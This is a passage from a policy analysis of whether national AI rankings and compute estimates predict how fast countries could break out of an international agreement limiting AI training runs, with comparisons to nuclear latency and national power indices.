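| United Arab Emirates | 8 | 10 | not listed | – | – |
| Japan | 9 | 11 | not listed | marginal | – |
| Canada | 10 | 8 | 1 | – | – |
| France | 13 | 6 | 1 | marginal | – |
| Germany | 15 | 9 | not listed | marginal | – |
| All except the United States and China | | | | about 10% | about 18% |

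"Not listed" means Stanford HAI's chart of selected places omits the country. Since the chart includes places with a single model, the true figure is probably zero or close to it. China's 30 models exclude Hong Kong, which has its own entry with one model. Pilz and colleagues use "marginal" for the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, and Epoch AI also uses it for France. A dash means there is no separate figure.

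Both rankings correctly put the United States and China in the top two places. The two countries account for about 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and 80 to 90 percent of the computing power.

Below them, the ranks are a much poorer guide. South Korea came third in notable models, close to its fourth and fifth places in the rankings. India's third place in Stanford's ranking is harder to defend. Epoch AI also keeps a wider count of publicly reported models, including small and obscure ones. Stanford HAI reports that by the end of 2025 this count had reached 1,618 for the United States, 849 for China, 229 for the United Kingdom, 141 for France and 125 for Canada. All of South Asia had 21, most of them Indian. Stanford HAI warns that developers in some regions report their models less systematically, but India would need more than ten times its reported number to overtake the United Kingdom.

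The computing shares call for more caution because the dataset behind them captures only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, and it probably covers governments better than companies. One additional large system could noticeably change the shares. Pilz and colleagues, who compiled the dataset, still consider the national distribution broadly representative because it agrees with other data. They suggest multiplying each country's total by five to ten to account for the missing systems. That would give the United States between 4 and 8.5 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, China between 550,000 and 1.1 million, and the whole European Union between 250,000 and 500,000.

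The comparison between the United States and China also depends on the unit. The American systems in the dataset are nearly five times as powerful as the Chinese ones in 16-bit arithmetic, and almost eight times as powerful in H100-equivalents, which the team calculates from the lowest precision each chip supports. Counting chips alone would overstate China's share of computing power. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a news report on Epoch AI's customs estimate, gives China about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their computing power, because Chinese buyers depend more on weaker chips. The American share of newly acquired computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

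There is little public data on the other nine countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers large American cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers. OECD's *AI Compute* counts the regions in which big cloud providers offer AI hardware. This covers more countries, but a region might have a few hundred chips or many thousands, and the count excludes private clusters such as xAI's.

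A country with a marginal share of the world's AI chips can still have a dangerous number of them. One percent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 is 171,000. If that many chips could all work together, they would complete a run the size of Grok 4's in less than three months at the speeds assumed in the earlier examples. So the United Kingdom or Japan might matter a lot to an agreement with a limit near the frontier, even though each has a tiny fraction of the American total.

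### Whose chips they are

A country's total also includes chips that its government may be unable to use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad. A host government could seize them, but would have to run them without the owner's engineers, software updates or spare parts.

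China has the reverse problem, because its companies rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that by the end of 2026 about 24 percent of China's computing power will come from data centres abroad, three quarters of them in Southeast Asia (iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026)). ByteDance, for example, reportedly uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner (NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*). If the host countries cut off access when China left an agreement, China would lose about a quarter of its computing power, and a run using all the rest would take about a third longer than it would have with full access.

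Even the chips inside a country may not suit a single large run. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories, so a government might have to take chips from search engines, advertising systems and cloud customers, and then find enough of them in one place. China looks weaker on this measure than its total computing power suggests. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 or so largest sites, including some still under construction, are in China. But all the listed sites together represent only about 27 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the list may omit large Chinese sites.

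Governments own a smaller share of this equipment than they used to. In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. China had 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers by 2025, compared with 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America. A government could redirect these machines faster than private ones, but the counts don't show how large the machines are.

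### Countries in the wrong place

As a guide to breakout capacity, Stanford's ranking almost certainly places India too high, and the Global AI Index places Singapore too high. Singapore has no listed notable model, and it shares the 18 percent of computing power outside the United States and China with every other country. Without a separate figure for Singapore's share, nobody can say how much too high it is. Spain and Luxembourg are seventh and 12th in Stanford's ranking, both ahead of France, which is hard to justify because France is fourth in the wider count of models.

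The United Kingdom's case is less clear. Its one notable model and marginal share of computing power don't suggest a rank of fourth or fifth, but it comes third in the wider count, so it may have more people with relevant experience than most countries ranked below it.

France therefore seems too low in Stanford's ranking. South Korea could reasonably be third in both rankings. Malaysia is probably too low too, since Taiwan News doesn't list it among the top 20 in the Global AI Index, but it hosts enough chips to interest ByteDance. Those chips might not help Malaysia train models itself, because it would also need skilled people, but an agreement that ignored Malaysia would leave out chips that others could use. Taiwan presents the same problem to a greater degree.

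Correlating countries' scores with their numbers of notable models doesn't settle the matter. For the top five countries in Stanford's ranking, whose scores Outlook Business gives, the correlation is 0.95, assuming that India had no notable models. That is mostly because the United States and China lead on both measures. Without them, the correlation is −0.57, but three countries are too few to show that a high score goes with few models. Adding the other countries in the table wouldn't help much, because nearly all of them have one notable model or none.

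### Points and months

Even if the order were right, the gaps between scores would still have to correspond to differences in time. The United States and China are the best pair to test because their figures are the most complete. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a secondary summary of public estimates, gives figures for investment and training computation, which the table combines with the figures above.

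| Measure | United States relative to China |
|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 1.7 times |
| Stanford score, 2025 edition | 2.1 times |
| AI computing power since 2022 | about 7 times |
| Projected capital spending by large technology companies, 2026 | about 7.5 times |
| Training computation | about 16 times |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | about 23 times |

The score most closely matches the count of models, which gives a small model the same weight as a frontier model. Capital spending matches computing power much better than private investment does, but Stanford's 2024 tool includes private investment and not capital spending.

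Heffernan also reports an Institute for Progress estimate that the American lead is about six and a half months. The institute calculates that having 16 times as much training computation would give a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lead in capability isn't the same as a difference in breakout time, but both can be measured in months.

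Point gaps in Stanford's 2025 edition do not convert reliably into time. The United States leads China by about 42 points. If that gap corresponded to six and a half months, India, 15 points below China, would be about ten weeks behind China, which is not believable for a country with no listed notable model. The United Kingdom would be three days behind South Korea, which is false precision.

A different scale would not fix this, because the same difference in chips can change breakout time by years or hardly at all. Ten percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. In theory, a country with that share could finish a Grok 4-sized run in eight or nine days, and the United States, with its larger share, could finish it in a little over one. Nobody is known to have trained a model on so many chips at once, so these are lower bounds. But if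 an agreement set its limit at a run of that size, preparation would take up almost all of the breakout time in both countries, and the huge American lead in chips might save only a week. Among countries with far fewer chips, a tenfold difference can change breakout time by years.

The American lead would matter more at a higher limit. If the forbidden run were a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, the computing alone would take China more than two years and the United States about four months. Any fixed conversion between ranking points and months of breakout time would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two agreements.

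### Figures from 2024

Republic World (2025) notes that the 2025 edition of Stanford's tool uses data for 2024. Even its newest figures were therefore almost 11 months old when it was published, and a year later they are almost 23 months old.

The largest training runs would have grown about twentyfold in those 23 months at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates. The world's stock of AI computing power has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), which would be nearly tenfold over 23 months. Growth may be slowing, since quarterly sales have grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If the stock grew at that rate, it would increase about sixfold in 23 months.

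So a country whose computing capacity has grown only as fast as the rest of the world's could now complete the same training run in a tenth to a sixth of the time it would have needed at the end of 2024.

Countries' computing capacity grows at different rates, so old data can rank them in the wrong order. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, China's share of AI supercomputer performance was about 20 percent at the start of 2019, about 40 percent at the start of 2022, and 15 percent by March 2025. The team is unsure whether the peak was real or a result of limited coverage. If it was real, figures from early 2022 would have greatly overstated China's share three years later.

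The delay matters most for smaller countries, where one project can greatly change the total. A frontier data centre can be built in about four months, so a rich government that had no large cluster at the end of 2024 could have bought 100,000 chips, built a site and finished training a Grok 4-sized model before late 2026 without affecting the published ranking.

A delay of 23 months is avoidable, even though some delay isn't. Epoch AI's customs estimate, released in late October 2026, included figures for the first half of that year, so its newest data were about four months old. People compiling an index with dozens of indicators presumably have to wait for the slowest sources.

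### Raising, lowering and hiding the figures

Governments can easily raise some of the figures, for instance by publishing an AI strategy. Stanford HAI advises readers to treat such strategies as statements of intent, and more than half of those adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies. Governments can increase their number of AI laws just as easily. Stanford HAI counts a large bill with several AI provisions as one law, so if the tool counts the same way, a parliament could gain points by passing the provisions separately.

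A government that wanted to seem less capable could withhold its supercomputers from the Top500. Asking companies to publish fewer papers and raise less private money would be slower and do more damage to the economy.

Hiding chips matters far more, and evidence from China suggests it can happen on a large scale even when there is no agreement to violate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. At the earlier speeds, 290,000 could finish a Grok 4-sized training run in about 50 days, and 1.6 million could finish it in about nine.

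Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first counts chips diverted from the legal supply chain, starting from a database of smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025 and correcting for false reports and undiscovered cases. The second estimates sales inside China from evidence such as the number of sellers and how much they trade. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. Their ranges overlap substantially, but both depend on guesses about what reporters and investigators missed.

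China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with chip smuggling but does not prove it, because two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

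Rented chips are hard to count too. The Institute for Progress says cloud providers and data-centre developers rarely reveal who their customers are or how much each one uses, and Chinese companies disclose very little. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained a model partly on restricted American chips in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

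ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's AI compute, which show how uncertain the total remains. One adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access. The other starts from demand, assuming that Chinese AI services keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy. Allowing for idle time and training raises this to a minimum of 558,000. The estimate then assumes that this is only 20 percent of China's chips, because many are in reserve, in transit or not yet online.

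Both methods give about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but that figure is uncertain. ChinaTalk considers 10 to 30 percent plausible for the last step, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. The two methods could also agree only because their errors happen to cancel out, a possibility acknowledged in the demand estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned AI clusters because too little is known about them.

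All of this happened while Chinese companies had commercial reasons to advertise their strength, which a state planning to break an agreement would not have. If its chips appeared in public data, inspectors could ask to see them, other governments could tighten export controls, and rivals could start preparing their own runs. A government may sometimes want to look stronger than it is, perhaps to get better terms in a negotiation, but then its public figures would be too high.

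Intelligence services could probably use satellite images, electricity use and informants to find a hidden cluster large enough for a training run near the frontier. A ranking's compilers work from what governments and companies publish, so they would be among the last to learn of the cluster.

### The case for using the rankings

The rankings correctly put the United States and China at the top, and both stay there in the Global AI Index even when its weights are chosen at random. A ranking is therefore a quick way for newcomers to learn which two countries matter most. An agreement that bound only these two would cover more than four fifths of the world's AI computing power.

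The rankings are also free and cover many countries. Public estimates of computing power give individual shares for two countries and little more than the word "marginal" for a few others, while the sixth edition of the Global AI Index covers 93. The best estimates may be secret. ChinaTalk hopes the American government has a better estimate than ChinaTalk's own, but a small country without a large intelligence service could not see it. That country would also have a say in a global agreement, and could reasonably prefer an imperfect public source to the word of a larger state. Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) notes that the indicators in Stanford's tool are openly available, so delegations that disagreed about a country could at least look at the same figures.

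A ranking might also help as a first screen. A country that does badly on research, investment, talent and infrastructure all at once is unlikely to train a frontier model on its own within a few months. The screen would miss a low-ranked country that hosts foreign chips or receives help from an ally, and it would not cover countries that the rankings leave out. It could still help a small team of analysts decide which twenty countries to study first.

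The strongest argument for using the rankings is that they help identify which countries could be capable of breakout in ten years, and an agreement might have to last that long. Chips can arrive within months, but universities, companies and a skilled workforce take years to build, and the rankings give these a lot of weight. A country that has them and lacks only chips may be able to buy the chips later. On this view, the most useful indicators for long-run forecasts are the ones least useful for predicting breakout in the next few months. Stanford HAI similarly recommends the tool for tracking how national positions change over time.

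China's experience gives this some support, since university research groups there went on to develop large models. India might follow the same path. Stanford HAI describes India as changing from a net exporter of AI talent to a net absorber, but the same report shows it had the largest net outflow of any country with 2025 figures.

The few available checks of the rankings' forecasts are less encouraging. In June 2023, the Global AI Index put Singapore, the United Kingdom and Canada ahead of South Korea. In 2025, South Korea apparently produced more notable models than those three combined. The index correctly identified the leaders but not the country that would come third. Two years is a short time to test a claim about decades, and South Korea's result depends mostly on one company. A fairer test would compare the first edition, from 2019, with the countries that can train frontier models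 in the early 2030s.

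## What earlier indices of nuclear capability and national power showed

We can't yet check what the AI rankings imply about the 2030s. But political scientists have been scoring states' capacity to build nuclear weapons since the 1980s, and we can now compare those scores with what the states did. Others have scored overall national power and checked those scores against wars.

### Adding up the ingredients of a bomb

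Stephen Meyer's *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984) set the pattern for later indices. Meyer listed what a simple weapons programme would need and chose ten indicators of whether a country had it. By that test, 34 states could have built nuclear weapons in 1982.

Jo and Gartzke (2007) cut the list to seven requirements for a statistical study of why states seek nuclear weapons. The table shows each requirement and what they accepted as evidence of it, according to their *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”* (2006).

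| Requirement | Evidence that a country meets it |
|---|---|
| Uranium | Known deposits or past production |
| Metallurgists | Production of steel or aluminium |
| Chemical engineers | Production of nitric or sulphuric acid |
| Nitric acid for explosives | Production of nitrogen fertiliser |
| Nuclear engineers | More than three years' experience with a reactor |
| Electronics and explosives specialists | A motor industry, and production of radios or televisions |
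| Electricity | At least 200 megawatts of capacity, or output equivalent to 50,000 tonnes of oil |

A country gets one point for each requirement it meets, so scores run from 0 to 7. Jo and Gartzke chose yes-or-no indicators because they saw no clear way to decide how much of each resource was enough. Yes-or-no scoring avoids one fault of the AI rankings, since a giant steel industry scores no higher than an adequate one, but it gives a car factory as much weight as uranium.

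They dropped Meyer's indicators for mining workers, cement, and coal or petroleum processing because these were too common to distinguish countries. Their scores still correlate with Meyer's at 0.987, which is good evidence of robustness, but both indices would share any mistake about what to count.

### North Korea and Trinidad and Tobago

Sagan (2010) points out in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* that Trinidad and Tobago scored higher than North Korea on an index of nuclear capability for 2001. Trinidad and Tobago lacked only uranium and reactor experience, which left it with 5 of 7 points. North Korea had 4 because it lacked chemical engineers, nitric acid and explosives specialists. Yet North Korea had already separated plutonium from the fuel of its Yongbyon reactor, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

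South Africa also scored poorly. It had built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and still held at least 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but it scored below Egypt, which had two research reactors. Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela had the maximum score of 7, although none of them could make the material for a bomb.

Trinidad and Tobago's 5 points are a case of compensability, because acid, metal and electricity made up for its lack of nuclear material. North Korea scored low for a different reason: the indicators were poor evidence of what they stood for. A closed, militarised country can train explosives experts without a consumer electronics industry, and by 2001 North Korea was a major exporter of long-range missiles. A stricter formula would not have corrected its score. Richard Stoll, who updated Meyer's data in the 1990s, treated every one of his criteria as necessary,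 so no strength could make up for a weakness. North Korea failed his test for 1992 as well, for lack of the same three things that had lowered its earlier score.

Sagan argues that the additive scores conflate self-sufficiency and latency. Self-sufficiency is whether a state could eventually build a bomb without outside help. Latency, which is close to breakout time, is how quickly it could build one from its current position. Self-sufficiency may be worth knowing over a long period, but no state has ever built nuclear weapons without some foreign help. The AI rankings mostly concern self-sufficiency.

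Confusing the two questions can affect opinions of a treaty. Stoll assumed that any country could buy uranium, and partly for that reason counted 48 capable states in 1992, compared with Meyer's 34 ten years earlier. The political scientist Jacques Hymans accepted Stoll's count and concluded that controls on the supply of nuclear technology were becoming less useful. Jo and Gartzke also doubted the value of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because technology seemed to be spreading faster than the treaty could restrain it. Sagan thinks both conclusions depend on exaggerated counts of capable states. Someone who assumed that the top thirty countries in an AI ranking were all close to a frontier model could similarly decide that an agreement on training was hopeless.

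The additive index had some value for its original purpose. Jo and Gartzke found that states with higher scores were more likely to start a weapons programme, so general industrial capacity helps predict which states will try to build weapons, though it is a much weaker predictor of which are close to succeeding.

### Counting enrichment and reprocessing plants

Making the fissile material is the hardest step in building a bomb. A state needs either an enrichment plant, which concentrates the useful isotope of uranium, or a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The Nuclear Latency dataset, which Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published in 2015, lists these plants rather than general industrial indicators such as steel and radios. It covers 241 plants in 31 countries from 1939 to 2012.

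The 31 countries include all ten that have built nuclear weapons, which are the states that mattered most. The list is a poor guide to intentions, because the other 21 had at least one plant but no bomb. It is shorter than Meyer's list or Stoll's, though it covers more than seventy years and each of theirs covers only one year.

The dataset gives each plant's years of operation, method, size class and any military use, as well as whether construction began in secret, whether inspectors had access and whether a foreign state helped, so researchers can set their own threshold for which plants to count. Someone who doubts that Yugoslavia's laboratory-scale plants made it a serious candidate can leave out all laboratories, which are 40 percent of the total. But a high threshold can exclude capable states, because Israel and North Korea made enough material for weapons without any plant of commercial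 size. Similarly, an AI register that included only the largest data centres might miss smaller ones capable of exceeding an agreement's compute limit if that limit were low.

Secrecy is a problem even for this dataset. Of the 31 countries, 21 built at least one plant covertly. Fuhrmann and Tkach could list these plants because they had since come to light, and they acknowledge that some recent ones may be missing. This delay matters less to historians than to negotiators, who need to know about a plant before it is finished.

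### From capability to time

A list of a country's nuclear plants doesn't show how long the country would need to build a bomb. *Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 book by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues, tried to estimate this by sorting countries into three groups, a classification Sagan reviews. It put nine countries with fissile material, including Japan, Canada and South Africa, a year from a bomb. It put fifteen with a reactor but no separated material four years away, and everyone else at least six.

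These estimates are in years, which makes them more useful than a score out of 7, but their record is mixed. Of the nine countries in the one-year group, only South Africa went on to build a bomb, in 1979. The book put Pakistan and Israel in the four-year group. By the dates in Jo and Gartzke, Pakistan had been running a weapons programme since 1972 but did not have a weapon until 1987, ten years after the estimate. They date Israel's ability to assemble a weapon to 1966, at least a decade before the book's estimate.

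Breakout time is hard to estimate partly because it depends on what the state wants to build. Outside observers often say Japan could have a nuclear weapon in six months to a year. A Japanese government study reportedly estimated three to five years, but that was for a prototype warhead small enough to fit on a missile, with new facilities to supply it. AI breakout time similarly depends on the size of the forbidden training run.

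Organisation matters as well, and neither kind of index measures it. Hymans later argued that highly personalised regimes build nuclear technology more slowly and fail more often. In Romania the president's wife, Elena Ceaușescu, ran the programme and chose scientists largely for their willingness to promote her for a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Sagan finds the theory promising but notes that North Korea succeeded under such a regime, and that Iraq's programme was much further along in 1991 than the CIA had thought. He doubts that any general measure of nuclear latency is possible, because states that start from the same technical position can take very different lengths of time to build a weapon.

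### Gross and net power

Indices of national power try to measure something even broader, but their users have wars to test them against. The most widely used in statistical research is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It takes a country's share of the world total for each of six things and averages the shares:

CINC = (population + urban population + iron and steel + energy use + military spending + military personnel) / 6

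As *The Balance of Power and War* explains, the result can run from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean one country had everything the index counts. World shares are easier to interpret than min-max scores, because a country with a tenth of the world's steel output scores 0.1 on steel however much the largest producer makes. But half the components count people, so a large population raises the score even if most of those people are poor.

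Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, argues that gross totals like these overrate poor, populous countries such as China and India. A government has to police, protect and provide for its people, and can use only what is left against a rival. In principle, the answer is a balance sheet that subtracts each country's liabilities from its assets, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of Beckley's later book. For comparisons across two centuries he uses a much simpler proxy:

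net power = GDP × GDP per capita

The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces this idea to the economic historian Paul Bairoch. The formula, GDP multiplied by GDP per capita, equals GDP squared divided by population. If two countries have equal economies and one has ten times as many people, the more populous country gets a tenth of the other's score.

The Opium Wars show why the net measure might work better. China lost to Britain even though its GDP and defence budget were more than twice Britain's and its army of 800,000 faced a British force of about 7,000. Britain never overtook China in total GDP, but it was far ahead on the net measure.

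Because one war is weak evidence, Beckley compared the proxy with GDP and CINC in three ways. He studied great-power rivalries in which gross and net measures differed greatly. He checked which measure best predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years. He also reran published statistical studies, replacing the original measure with the proxy. The proxy predicted the outcomes more accurately and improved the fit of most of the studies. Caleb Pomeroy responded to the article, and the journal published the exchange as Pomeroy and Beckley (2019), *Correspondence*.

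Beckley's result does not clearly support the AI rankings' per-capita measures. It improves a total by bringing in population, but his formula uses population to estimate a cost, and that estimate can be badly wrong at the extremes. For 2024, the formula puts Luxembourg slightly ahead of India, although Luxembourg had a GDP of about $93 billion and fewer than 700,000 people, while India had a GDP of about $3.9 trillion and 1.45 billion people.

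*The Balance of Power and War* describes a newer measure, surplus domestic product, which avoids this by subtracting the minimum cost of keeping the population alive from GDP. If that cost were $1,000 per person each year, India would have about $2.5 trillion left and Luxembourg about $92 billion.

For breakout capacity, the equivalent would be a country's total chips minus those it could not divert from other uses. That number may be close to the total. A government has to keep its people fed during a war, but it could suspend chatbots and advertising systems for the few weeks or months of a training run if it accepted the complaints and lost income.

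The AI rankings most need a test against outcomes like Beckley's. Nobody has broken an agreement on AI training, so there is no direct outcome to predict. A reasonable substitute would be the date each country first trained a model using more than a given amount of computation. A ranking published before those dates should place the early countries above the late ones, and do so more accurately than GDP alone.

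### Chips compared with fissile material

Chips are to a training run roughly what fissile material is to a bomb, the scarce input that can limit how fast the work goes. A register of large AI clusters, listing the size, owner and location of each, would therefore be a better starting point for a breakout estimate than a broad index.

The comparison is much weaker for the time it takes to acquire the scarce input. A 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which Sagan also reviews, found that countries took an average of 14 years to produce significant quantities of material with centrifuges and ten with reprocessing. Of the 18 countries interested in centrifuges, only seven succeeded. Neighbours of a country with no plant could therefore usually expect years of warning, whereas a country that can buy chips could have a large cluster within months.

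Fissile material also lasts, so South Africa's enriched uranium was as much of a concern in 2002 as when the country made it. The chips a country has today will soon be a small part of what a frontier training run needs. An AI register would therefore have to be updated almost continuously, while a list of enrichment plants can go a year without much change.

Renting chips has no close nuclear parallel either. Several countries can own an enrichment plant together, as Britain, the Netherlands and Germany do through the company Urenco, but someone still has to ship the uranium to the customer. A developer that rents chips abroad can download the finished model.

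Expertise crosses borders in both nuclear technology and AI. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology and bomb designs, and 27 of the 31 countries in the Nuclear Latency dataset had foreign help with at least one plant. But recipients still had to build the plants and run them for years. Engineers who have trained a frontier AI model, however, could start work as soon as their new employer had a cluster, so a register of chips would need an accompanying list of the few teams that know how to use them.
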